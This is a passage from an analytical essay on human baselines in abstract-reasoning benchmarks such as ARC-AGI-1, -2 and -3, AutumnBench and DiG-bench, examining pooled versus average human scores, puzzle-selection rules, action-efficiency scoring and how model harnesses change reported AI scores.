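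*Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) found that first-attempt success on 75 ARC puzzles ranged from 12.3% of participants on the hardest puzzle to 98.4% on the easiest. The median across puzzles was 73.9%, well above the first-attempt averages that LeGris and colleagues found. The two studies used different participants and different puzzles, so the gap does not show which group was better at ARC.

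### A crowd and a single good solver

At least one person solved 790 of the 800 puzzles in LeGris and colleagues' study. This is an easier standard to meet than it may sound. If each person has a probability p of solving a puzzle, the chance that at least one of n people solves it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If only one person in four can solve a puzzle, the chance that at least one of ten randomly chosen people solves it is 1 − 0.75^10, or about 94%. A pooled score would therefore very likely count the puzzle as solved, although most people fail it.

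The crowd also had far more guesses than any single solver. Each puzzle received about 20 answers, while a machine usually gets two, and the crowd received credit if any of its answers was right. Someone who gave a puzzle to ten people would still have to work out which answer was correct.

LeGris and colleagues treat the pooled figure as a measure of competence, meaning what people can do in principle, and the averages as a measure of performance, or "how a paid Internet worker from Amazon Mechanical Turk will typically do". The pooled figure is good evidence that nearly every puzzle can be solved by people who aren't experts, but it is a poor benchmark for one machine working alone.

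How far the GPT-4o system trails people depends heavily on which human figure is used. With two attempts at the evaluation set, the system scored 42%, about 18 percentage points behind the average worker and about 56 points behind the crowd, who between them solved 97.8%.

*ARCANA* (2026), a newer benchmark of 200 abstraction and analogy tasks, shows a similar gap. People averaged 68.96%, while at least two people solved 96% of the tasks, with small typing errors forgiven in both cases. One of the tasks with fewer than two solvers relied on Kepler's second law of planetary motion. Only one of the six participants knew the law, and that person solved the task, so it counts as solvable by people only if one solver is enough.

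A high score by one person is different evidence, because it shows that somebody can do well on a whole test. The two people who tried ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. The average worker scored 64.2% with three attempts on the public puzzles, which are generally easier, so these two people were probably more than 30 points better than a typical worker. Chollet and colleagues do not say who the two were or how they were chosen. They also write that highly intelligent people could solve more than 97% of the first version's puzzles with little effort, but two testers are weak evidence for a claim about highly intelligent people in general.

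LeGris and colleagues' data can't identify the people who would score 97% on a hundred puzzles, because most participants saw only five. A person who can solve 80% of the puzzles will get all five right about a third of the time.

### Where the 100% on ARC-AGI-2 comes from

ARC Prize's leaderboard has listed a human score of 98% for ARC-AGI-1 and 100% for ARC-AGI-2. The 98% is the score of one of the two private testers and the 100% is a pooled figure, so the difference doesn't show that people find the newer puzzles easier. Chollet and colleagues designed ARC-AGI-2 to be harder for people as well as machines.

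The human study took place between November 2024 and May 2025, mostly in San Diego. The researchers counted results by test pair (one test grid and its answer) because about a third of the puzzles have more than one. The 407 participants made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test pairs, and 8,277 (62%) succeeded.

The 100% follows from the way the researchers chose the final puzzles. They removed every puzzle that fewer than two people had solved even in part, so the rest would show 100% however hard people found them. A puzzle with several test grids could pass the initial rule if two people each solved one grid and failed the others. Nobody had to score 100% to produce the figure. The average participant attempted only about 33 test pairs, so the study was not designed to give anyone a score on a full test.

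This also means that no machine can beat the 100% figure. If that figure is the human baseline, a system that solves 95% of the puzzles is still below the human level, even if hardly any individual could do as well.

There are several averages for human performance on ARC-AGI-2. When the benchmark came out in March 2025, before testing had finished, eWeek reported an average of 60%. The final figure for all candidate puzzles was 62%. On the puzzles that the researchers kept, people succeeded in 66% of their attempts at test pairs, but averaging the success rates for each puzzle gives 75%.

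Averaging by puzzle gives every puzzle the same weight, while averaging by attempt gives more weight to puzzles that more people tried. Suppose two people try an easy puzzle and both solve it, and ten people try a hard one and four solve it. The average by puzzle is 70%, but six of the twelve attempts succeeded, so the average by attempt is 50%.

Both figures include the public training set, where the researchers put puzzles that most people solved easily, so neither describes how people do on the puzzles that decide a machine's score. ARC Prize scores commercial models on a semi-private set of 120 puzzles, which it shows only to systems it tests. According to a chart in Chollet and colleagues' paper, an average of about 4.8 people solved each semi-private puzzle. About nine or ten people tried each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, so a typical participant solved 48% to 53% of the semi-private puzzles they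 tried (4.8/10 to 4.8/9).

This estimate is rough because it relies on a reading of a chart, and the number of people who tried each puzzle varied from two to ten. If fewer people than average tried the semi-private puzzles, the true success rate was higher. Still, it is the best available figure for what one ordinary person would score on that set. It should also hold for the private set, because the researchers matched the average human accuracy of the evaluation sets to within one percentage point. It is lower than the 60.2% that online workers scored with two attempts at each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1's evaluation set, which fits the intention to make the puzzles harder.

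### What the two-person rule lets through

A rule that requires two solvers out of about nine excludes impossible puzzles, but it lets through some that nearly everyone fails. Take a puzzle that one person in nine can solve, and suppose nine people try it. The chance that at least two of them succeed is

1 − (8/9)^9 − 9 · (1/9) · (8/9)^8 ≈ 0.26

where the terms after the 1 are the chance that nobody solves it and the chance that exactly one person does. About a quarter of such puzzles would therefore pass. For a puzzle that one person in four can solve the chance is 70%, and for one that half of people can solve it is 98%.

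The number of very hard puzzles in the test then depends on how many the researchers wrote. If they start with 100 puzzles that one person in nine can solve and 100 that half of people can solve, about 26 of the harder puzzles and 98 of the easier ones will pass, so the harder ones will make up about a fifth of the finished test. The real mixture is unknown, but Chollet and colleagues' chart shows more than 300 candidates with fewer than two solvers, so hard candidates were not rare.

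The rule also makes the surviving puzzles look easier than they are if the averages come from the same attempts used to select the puzzles, as they appear to here. A puzzle that one in nine people (11%) can solve passes only if at least two of its nine testers solve it. When such a puzzle passes, 2.3 testers have solved it on average, which makes the solve rate look like 26%. For a puzzle that half of people can solve, the distortion is less than one percentage point. A new group of testers would therefore probably do a little worse than the published averages. The usual remedy is to select the puzzles with one group and measure the baseline with another.

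### Pay, time and ambiguous puzzles

These scores depend on how hard people tried. LeGris and colleagues paid each worker $10, plus $1 if the worker had solved one randomly chosen puzzle and described the solution adequately, so a worker who gave up quickly earned almost as much as one who persisted. About one in ten wrong answers was a copy of a grid already on the screen. Some of these may have been honest guesses, but others probably came from people who wanted to move on. The researchers note that a bigger reward for correct answers might have changed the average.

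The ARC-AGI-2 participants had a much stronger incentive to succeed, because they received $5 for each correct puzzle. But their sessions lasted a fixed 90 minutes, so they could earn more by skipping hard puzzles. In ten minutes, a person working at the median pace of 2.3 minutes per test pair could try four other puzzles and, at a 62% success rate, expect to earn about $12, while spending that time on one hard puzzle would earn at most $5. Any view longer than five seconds counted as an attempt, so skipping a puzzle after a brief look would have lowered the average. Chollet and colleagues observed that most participants worked through the puzzles in order, occasionally returning to ones they had failed, but this does not show how long they persisted before moving on.

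The studies also disagree about how long people need. Chollet and colleagues write that people could often solve ARC-AGI-1 puzzles "almost instantaneously". LeGris and colleagues measured an average of 4 minutes 19 seconds per attempt on the training set and 6 minutes 39 seconds on the evaluation set. Johnson and colleagues' participants took just over three minutes per puzzle. Participants in the ARC-AGI-2 study took 2.7 minutes on average to complete a puzzle, although their puzzles were harder.

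Much of this disagreement probably comes from differences in what each study timed. Drawing a large grid cell by cell can take much longer than seeing the rule. LeGris and colleagues tried to isolate thinking time by adding up only the pauses of five seconds or more that came before correct answers. They got 1 minute 6 seconds for the training set and 1 minute 37 seconds for the evaluation set. In Johnson and colleagues' study, people waited 36 seconds on average before their first action. These measurements do not support "almost instantaneously" for a typical puzzle, though it may be right for the easiest ones. A time from one study also cannot serve as a baseline for another, because the studies differed in their editing tools, pay and definition of an attempt.

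A low success rate can also mean that a puzzle has more than one reasonable answer. ARC Prize allows two attempts partly because some of its puzzles are ambiguous by design. If a puzzle had three equally good answers, even a perfect reasoner with two attempts would match the answer key only two times out of three. Low scores on such a puzzle would be due to missing information, as with the sequence 1, 2, 4 described earlier, rather than poor reasoning.

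Success rates alone can't show whether a puzzle is ambiguous or just hard, but the wrong answers might help. On an ambiguous puzzle, many of the answers marked wrong should be the same. LeGris and colleagues measured the variety of wrong answers by dividing the number of different wrong grids by the number of all submitted grids. This ratio was higher on puzzles with lower success rates, with correlations of −0.81 on the training set and −0.88 on the evaluation set. That seems to favour difficulty over ambiguity, but the ratio tends to rise whenever fewer people succeed, whatever the reason. A better test would use only the wrong answers and measure how often they match.

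### How well the studies report their baselines

The requirements for human baselines in *STREAM (ChemBio)* also apply to puzzles. They cover the number of participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them and the test conditions. Another requirement, directly relevant to ARC, is that a report should justify its choice of human figure if that figure is neither an average nor the same measure as the model's.

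LeGris and colleagues meet most of these requirements. They name the recruitment service, describe the pay and the interface, give ranges that allow for dropouts, and have released every submission so that others can recalculate the scores. They report participants' age and sex but not their education. Johnson and colleagues give similar detail about their smaller group.

Chollet and colleagues report the number of participants, their pay, the setting, and some of what participants said about their jobs and experience, but not how they were recruited. None of the recorded characteristics, including experience with programming and puzzles, was clearly related to performance. The researchers take this as a sign that the puzzles measure general problem solving. That interpretation is reasonable, but it relies on self-reports and on people who were able and willing to attend a 90-minute session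 in person. The paper gives no uncertainty ranges for its averages.

The paper uses the pooled 100% to show that people can solve the puzzles, and the figure is justified for that purpose. On a leaderboard, beside the average scores of individual models, it fails the requirement because it is neither an average nor the measure used for the models. The 97% and 98% from ARC-AGI-1's private testers are the right kind of score, but there is no account of who the testers were, so we can't tell from their scores how common such ability is.

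### AI scores in December 2026

Machines first overtook typical human performance on ARC-AGI-1. In late 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% on the benchmark's semi-private puzzles at an estimated cost of $200 per puzzle, and 88% at $20,000 per puzzle. Chollet and colleagues describe this as the first time a system passed the nominal human baseline. On ARC-AGI-2, the best system they list scored only 3% as of May 2025.

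That lead did not last long. In ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of model scores up to 20 November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 all score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. On ARC-AGI-2 they score 95.8%, 94.2% and 93.8% respectively, each more than 40 percentage points above the estimate for a typical participant. A much weaker model, Inkling 2 Mini from Thinking Machines, matches that participant with 49.3%.

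The leading models' 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 is about level with the best individual human scores, those of the two private testers, though the models and the people worked on different hidden sets. Nobody has published a score by an outstanding person on the full semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, so we don't know whether the best people would do better or worse than the models' 95.8%.

Ten entries in the table, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, score exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, although their ARC-AGI-2 scores range from 89.2% to 95.8%. The semi-private set for ARC-AGI-1 has 100 puzzles, so these systems lose credit on only one or two. Such different models are unlikely to get the same score by chance. One explanation is that one or two puzzles have ambiguous or faulty answer keys, but the table does not show which puzzles the models missed.

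Most of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that people failed probably have one best answer, which people missed because the puzzle was hard or because they moved on too soon. A system with two attempts per puzzle scored 95.8%. If many of the puzzles had three or more equally good answers, that score would have taken a great deal of luck, unless training on similar puzzles had taught the system which answers ARC's designers prefer.

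ARC Prize also runs a competition on the Kaggle website, where systems must work without internet access and on limited hardware. For 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set a target of 85% on the private set. This target is above every average from the human study and below the pooled 100%, so it does not match the performance of any measured group of people.

The organisers released the results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85%. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Chen also received the Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

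Another high-scoring entry, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), used an open language model compressed to fit on four graphics processors. Several copies of the model separately wrote and tested programs that might transform the grids, and a further step inspected their solutions and revised the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard within a twelve-hour limit. The competition's 2025 rules allowed the same twelve hours for 240 puzzles, or three minutes each, which is close to the 2.7 minutes people took to complete one.

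Much smaller systems can also do fairly well. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters (the numbers a network learns), trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. That is around 70% of a typical human participant's score, though the network is far too small to have the broad abilities of a large language model.

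## Efficiency: how many moves people and machines need in an unfamiliar game

In ARC-AGI-3, the score depends partly on how many moves a solver makes the first time it plays a game, a measure ARC Prize calls action efficiency. Grid puzzles give credit for the right answer no matter how the solver reached it. Action efficiency is closer to Chollet's definition of intelligence than a puzzle score is, because every exploratory move counts against the player.

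Of the benchmark's 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private, and 55 are fully private and reserved for competitions. Each game is a series of levels, played without instructions or a stated goal. On every turn the player presses a key, clicks a cell or undoes the last move. Nothing changes until the player acts, so fast reflexes don't help.

The first level is a tutorial, and later levels combine rules from the earlier ones. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, random moves win the first level of the public game ls20 about once in 355 tries, which is more often than the designers' general limit of once in 10,000.

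### Ten strangers per game

ARC Prize tested the games on members of the public, who came to a centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. They were paid $115 to $140 to take part, plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game, and each person had one attempt at a game they had never seen before. They could restart the level they were on but could not return to one they had finished. Staff asked players to wrap up a game after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30.

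The paper reports that 486 participants made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. The baseline for any single game rests on about ten players, but the average is only about seven attempts per game, probably because the researchers did not count plays of 30 moves or fewer. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, which accompanied the release of recordings from the public games, gives 458 participants. Neither document explains the difference, but the 28 missing participants may be people whose sessions the researchers discarded because they rushed through the games with little effort. Both participant totals cover the whole testing programme, including games that never entered the benchmark.

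In the published recordings of the public games, people reached the end in 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. ARC Prize's headline figure, that humans can solve 100% of the games, is also correct, but it counts games rather than plays. As with ARC-AGI-2, the 100% follows from the selection rule, which here admitted a game only if at least two people independently finished it.

Completion rates differ greatly between games. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35 and two of 12 finished sp80. In 15 of the 25 public games, fewer than half of the plays reached the end. lp85 accounts for 54 of the 342 plays but only 15 of the finishes. If every game has equal weight, the average completion rate rises to 45%.

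Finishing a whole game is a strict standard. In lf52, four of 11 people completed all ten levels. Another four completed nine, so these four had learned most of the rules. But the paper describes the private games, which decide a machine's official score, as significantly harder for both people and machines, so a typical person would probably finish fewer than 42% of them.

Many of the failed attempts probably ended because the player chose to quit. Half of them lasted less than 5.9 minutes, though players had at least 20. As in the ARC-AGI-2 study, the pay gave people a reason to leave a confusing game and start another. An AI agent doesn't face this choice and usually plays until it wins or the testing software stops it.

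### From moves to a score

ARC Prize converts move counts into a score called Relative Human Action Efficiency. The score for one level is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

where h is the human baseline in moves and a is the number of moves the agent made. A level the agent doesn't complete scores zero. If the baseline is 10 moves and the agent takes 20, the ratio is one half and the level score is 25%. If it takes 100 moves, the score is 1%. The paper's reason for squaring the ratio is that half marks would be too generous for an agent that needs twice as many moves as people.

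The score counts only moves that affect the game, so a model can reason for an hour or run a program between two moves without lowering its score.

Later levels carry more weight than earlier ones. For a game with n levels, of which the agent completes the first k, the score is

E = min( (1 + … + k) / (1 + … + n), (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + … + n) )

In a game with five levels, the weights add up to 15. An agent that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. It would still score 40% if it had needed half as many moves as people on those three levels, because the first term in the formula caps the score for each level. The final score is the average over all games.

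Unlike the formula above, the one printed in the paper squares the whole of min(1.15, h/a), which would let a level score as much as 1.15², or 132%. But the paper's text and ARC Prize's scoring documentation both give a maximum of 115% per level, so the square almost certainly belongs inside the bracket.

The difference affects agents that play some levels very well and others badly. If an agent reaches the maximum on the first four of five levels and takes twice the baseline number of moves on the last, it scores (10 × 1.15 + 5 × 0.25)/15, or 85%, with a maximum of 115% per level. With the printed formula, it would score 96.5%.

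Because the maximum score for a level is above 100%, an agent can also get a perfect score for the game without matching the human baseline on every level. An agent that scores 115% on each of the first four levels can take about 20% more moves than the baseline on the fifth and still score 100% overall. ARC Prize's account of the human data describes a score of 100% as matching or beating the median person's efficiency on every level, which is stricter than what the formula requires.

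To limit costs, ARC Prize also applies a rule that is not in the formula: it stops an agent that has used five times the baseline number of moves on a level. Levels come in order, so an agent stopped on one level also loses all the later ones. The paper calls the effect on scores negligible because an agent that slow would earn no more than 4% for the level anyway, but the later levels can be worth far more. For example, an agent that needs six times the baseline on the first of five levels and then matches people on the rest would score about 94% without the cut-off and nothing with it. People had a time limit but no limit on moves, so a person could start this slowly and still finish.

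### Whose moves set the baseline

The human baseline h was originally the number of moves made by the second-best player on each level. In April 2026 ARC Prize replaced this with the median number of moves among players who completed the level. If an even number of players completed the level, the baseline is the higher of the two middle values.

Suppose four people complete a level in 10, 12, 20 and 30 moves. An agent that takes 20 moves would score 36% under the old rule, where the baseline is 12 moves, and 100% under the new one, where it is 20.

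ARC Prize said it changed the baseline to reduce the effect of luck. Players had submitted nearly a million results on the public games, and these showed at least one level where an early choice could put the shortest solution out of reach, without the player having any way to know. With a baseline taken from one of the fastest runs, a player could lose much of the score through a single unlucky move. The organisation also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, because some players had beaten the baseline by a wide margin on nearly every level but still scored below 100% overall because of one poor level. It estimated that the two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point for people and machines. The choice of baseline could matter much more for a system that completes most levels, as the best ones did by the autumn.

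The new baseline is easier to match than the old one, but it still doesn't describe a typical person, because it leaves out everyone who failed. Of the 14 people who started the game bp35, only two completed the last level, and the baseline there is the slower person's result. The last levels also carry the most weight. When ARC Prize compares a model with the median person on the hardest levels, it is using only the minority who got that far.

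An average that includes the failures is much lower. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official recordings that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. The estimate is plausible, since about 45% of players finish an average public game and others earn partial credit, though OpenAI had an interest in showing that its models were not far behind people. A machine that scores 48% on those games has therefore matched the average tester, but it would have to match the successful players of each game to score 100%.

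### From under 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best general-purpose model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.5%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4%. Some much simpler systems had scored higher. The winner of a preview competition the year before scored 12.58% on three hidden games with a small neural network that learned which actions would change the picture. The network explored as widely as it could to find a win, so its higher score suggests that the large models were failing even to explore usefully.

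By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% in September, depending on its harness, the software that passes the game to the model and controls its memory and tools. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features the model's developer built for it.

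TecStudio reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 (*GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas*). Faisal lists both of the model's scores and those of its main rivals.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
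| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

With the Provider Adapter and the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. That run scored 98.6%, and the 99.9% score came from a lower reasoning setting. ARC Prize found that the best models either fail to understand a game or understand it and then play about as efficiently as people. It had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines, because a machine might need far more exploration to solve a game.

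This result is a real reversal since March, but moves are only one part of the effort of learning a game, and they take people very little effort. Participants earned money for finishing games, however many moves they used, and pressing a key to see what happens is often quicker than thinking about it. A model can reason at length before each move. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its participants about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses. The paper argues that counting moves makes it possible to compare people and machines on one scale, but this measure leaves out computation, on which the two differ most.

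Smaller systems did well too. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track of the offline Kaggle competition with a score of 72.56%, according to Faisal, and the track's $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed.

The system that Frieder describes also played these games and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, using one graphics processor for nine hours. Its agents test ideas about a game in short bursts of moves. They record confirmed rules, ruled-out ideas and reusable scripts in files, and return to these files when the model's record of the game grows too long. Nobody trained the model on the test games. The system scored higher than GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7%, but it played a different set of games and used software written for this competition.

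### What a model may remember

The same model scored both 62.7% and 99.9%, a gap larger than those between many competing models. The issue is what it means to test a machine under the same conditions as a person.

In March, ARC Prize held that official scores should be obtained without a harness. People arrive at the testing centre with no special preparation, and ARC Prize argued that a future AGI won't need any either. It worried that a clever harness would measure its designer's intelligence. The evidence included a Duke University harness that raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game, but left it at 0% on another that the harness's designers had not seen. ARC Prize also released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

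Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, later reported similar gains across the whole public set. Their harness has the model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan moves. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored 99%. But when the first model scored below 80 on a game, the second played it too, and the researchers kept the better score. Human participants had a single attempt, so the 99% is more comparable to the pooled human figure than to one player's score.

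OpenAI objected to the official tests for a different reason. Any such test needs a harness, the software that passes the game to the model, but OpenAI considered two features of the official one harmful. First, it discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Second, the harness dropped the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. That is enough for about 42 grids, since a 64-by-64 grid takes at least 4,096 characters. By comparison, people in the think-aloud study *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) averaged about 950 actions per successful game.

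OpenAI changed both features by letting the model keep its reasoning and having it summarise old material instead of losing it, a step called compaction. Both settings were already standard in OpenAI's products. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. The news site The Decoder compared the new score with the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but the two may not be comparable. OpenAI's figure is for the easier public games, while 30.2% is about four times the earlier 7.8% record, which suggests it was scored on the semi-private games.

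Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's argument. According to The Decoder, he considers general-purpose settings fair if their makers did not develop them for ARC-AGI-3 and any customer can use them. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but thought it acceptable if the tester reports the settings and the cost. Distinguishing general-purpose settings from game-specific ones is sensible because a general memory feature adds no knowledge about the games, while a harness written by someone who has played them may contain the insights that the benchmark is supposed to test.

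GPT-6 Astra's results show how much of the difficulty was memory. The model scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every reasoning setting with the Provider Adapter, but only between 17.5% and 62.7% with the Standard harness. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that it did far better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. In the 167 cases it solved with both harnesses, it was also more than three times as fast with the adapter and used about half as many tokens, the small units of text companies use to measure a model's work.

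The lowest of these scores may have a similar explanation. With the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off but only 17.5% at the "low" setting. With reasoning off, the model may put more of its thinking into its visible reply, which this harness carries forward to the next turn. At the low setting, some of that thinking may move into private reasoning and be lost before the next turn, which could lower the score. ARC Prize doesn't offer an explanation, so this is a guess.

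The same model can also look much better or worse depending on which rows of the table a writer chooses. Constantin notes that news reports, including one from her own outlet, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The first score used the Provider Adapter and the second used the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the 99.9% in its summary of the results.

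People remember their earlier moves and the reasons for them without a harness, so the Provider Adapter is the fairer of the two conditions for comparing the model with people. A person playing under the same limits that GPT-5.6 Sol had in the official harness would have to forget every thought after each key press and rely on a few notes and a partial list of moves. Nobody has measured how people play under those limits, but their scores would surely be lower.

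The adapter doesn't make conditions equal either, since a written record may preserve details that a person would forget. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, in which the model could write and run code. In one maze-like game, it wrote separate programs for finding routes, fighting guards and predicting patrols. ARC Prize noted that its human participants had no code interpreter or scratch pad, and described the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

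ARC Prize now reports both main scores, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* labels each result by which setup produced it. The Standard harness compares models under one simple set of rules, and ARC Prize still believes a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the memory its developer designed for it. ARC Prize called GPT-6 Astra's result a major milestone but said it was not claiming that the model was AGI.

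### The same games in text

People also see the games as moving pictures, while models receive each grid as a long string of symbols. Finding a shape in 4,096 symbols takes far more work than seeing it on a screen, even if both had identical information, as ARC Prize states.

*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) tried to remove this difference. Its 70 games also hide the rules and the goal, but they usually show only a short line of text each turn. On the levels that both people and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed, people took 49 steps on average and the model took 46, which was not a reliable difference. The study also translated five ARC-AGI-3 games into this format. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all five in about as many steps as people did, although it had scored 0.4% on the official ARC-AGI-3 benchmark.

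This suggests that a good part of the original gap came from vision and memory, since the harness for the text games preserved the model's reasoning. It doesn't show that Gemini 3.1 Pro was as good as people at discovering rules, because the comparison includes only levels that both completed. The model won only 18 of the 70 games, while at least one person had won each game on a first attempt. However, some of these players came from puzzle-solving communities, and they could use pen and paper.

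When the researchers told the model the rules, it won 69 games. The hard part was therefore finding the rules, which the model could nearly always apply once it had them. Similarly, ARC Prize observed that stronger models play efficiently once they understand a game. A move count includes both the moves used to find the rules and those used to carry out a plan. The ARC-AGI-3 paper tries to separate the two by also estimating the fewest moves a player who already knows the rules would need to finish a level. Subtracting that estimate from the number of moves in the best first-time run gives a rough measure of how many moves exploration takes.

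### AutumnBench

In ARC-AGI-3, every experiment uses a move. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutumnBench, a benchmark that lets players experiment freely and then tests what they have learned. It has 43 small grid worlds, including simulations of plant growth and versions of strategy games, and chance affects what happens in 17 of them. A player first explores a world without any goal or score, and can reset it at any time. When the player chooses to move on, they take one of three tests.

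In the first test, the player watches a sequence with parts of the picture hidden and picks the missing piece of the last frame from six options. In the second, one of the world's rules changes during play, and the player has to report when. In the third, the player has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement. Each world has all three tests, for a total of 129 tasks. A player who has learned only how to win one game would do badly on at least some of them.

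Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people online and compared them with five AI models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. People did better than every model in every world and on all three kinds of test. Twenty people tried each task, and the researchers used their 80th-percentile score as the human result, rather than the average. Because online workers vary a great deal in effort, they say, this score represents the average person who is paying attention.

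That choice makes a large difference on tasks marked simply right or wrong, because the score at the 80th percentile is already 100% if five of the twenty people succeed. The researchers gave each model only one attempt per task because of the cost. If people and a model each had a one-in-four chance of solving any task, the model would score about 25%, while the human score would be 100% on about 59% of the tasks, the chance that at least five people in twenty succeed. Some of the reported gap must therefore come from the scoring. Running each model twenty times and taking its 80th percentile would be a fairer comparison.

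The models also had the advantage of unlimited time for each step. For people, the worlds ran at three to eight frames per second and advanced even if the person did nothing.

The study is more informative about how people explore. People reset the worlds more often than the average model in 33 of the 43 cases, while Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet never used the reset in 31 of them. After a reset, people also tended to repeat much of what they had done just before it. On a scale where 1 means the moves before and after a reset match completely, people averaged 0.64 and the models between 0.19 and 0.36. Repeating a sequence with a small change is a good way to find out what caused a result, and Warrier and colleagues think people were doing this, though they note that the evidence is only a correlation. Researchers could test the idea by removing the reset button and checking whether people learn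 less.

The models' written reasoning points to a second weakness. During the test, some models noticed evidence that contradicted the rules they had worked out earlier, but still answered by those rules. People can make the same mistake, as the number experiments with "multiples of three" showed, but in these worlds they made it less often or recovered better.

Warrier and colleagues also ranked the five models by cost to see whether spending more on computation would help. Scores rose steadily with cost in 25 worlds but not in the other 18, which they took as a sign of limits that more computation won't remove. This is weak evidence, because the models came from four companies and differed in much more than how long they reasoned. All five are also far weaker than the models that later succeeded on ARC-AGI-3, where scores rose from under 1% to nearly 100% in about six months.

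## The task-generating distribution: why an average depends on who chose the tasks

Nearly every score in the preceding sections is an average over tasks that somebody chose. Everyone who tried the ARC-AGI-3 game r11l finished it, while few people finished bp35. If the designers had written more games like r11l, the human completion rate would have been higher, even though nobody would have played better. The machines' scores would have changed too, though not necessarily by the same amount.

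### How the mix of tasks decides a ranking

Suppose a test contains n kinds of task. A solver's expected score is

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where s₁ is the solver's success rate on the first kind of task, w₁ is that kind's share of the test, and so on. The shares add up to 1. The success rates depend on the solver, but the shares depend on whoever built the test.

Suppose solver A solves 90% of number series and 30% of grid puzzles, while solver B solves 60% of each. If series make up a quarter of the test, A scores 0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 30 = 45%, below B's 60%. If they make up three quarters, A scores 75%. A's score is 30 + 60w percent, where w is the fraction of the test made up of series, so A ranks higher only when series make up more than half of the test.

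The flip is possible only because each solver does better than the other on some kind of task. In the AutumnBench study, people beat every model in all 43 worlds, so reweighting those worlds could shrink the gap but not reverse it, though a test built from other worlds could. Where people and machines have different weaknesses, as they seem to on list functions, the mix of tasks can decide which group has the higher average.

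The shares can also change while the tasks stay the same, so the human average on ARC-AGI-2 depends on whether each attempt or each puzzle counts equally.

### If every problem counted equally

Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that an average over every possible problem, each weighted equally, cannot distinguish one method from another. A designer who wants to compare methods therefore has to choose which problems to include or how to weight them.

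In a small example, a solver sees the first three digits of a four-digit sequence of 0s and 1s and predicts the fourth. There are 16 such sequences, and two of them share each three-digit opening, one ending in 0 and the other in 1. After 0, 1, 0, a solver that continues the alternation answers 1, and a solver that always breaks the pattern answers 0. Over all 16 sequences, each solver is right eight times, which is also the average for tossing a coin.

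Wolpert and Macready's theorem is about search. An algorithm looks for the highest or lowest value of an unknown function f by trying one input after another. After m different inputs it has seen a list of values, y. For any two algorithms a and b,

Σ_f P(y | f, m, a) = Σ_f P(y | f, m, b)

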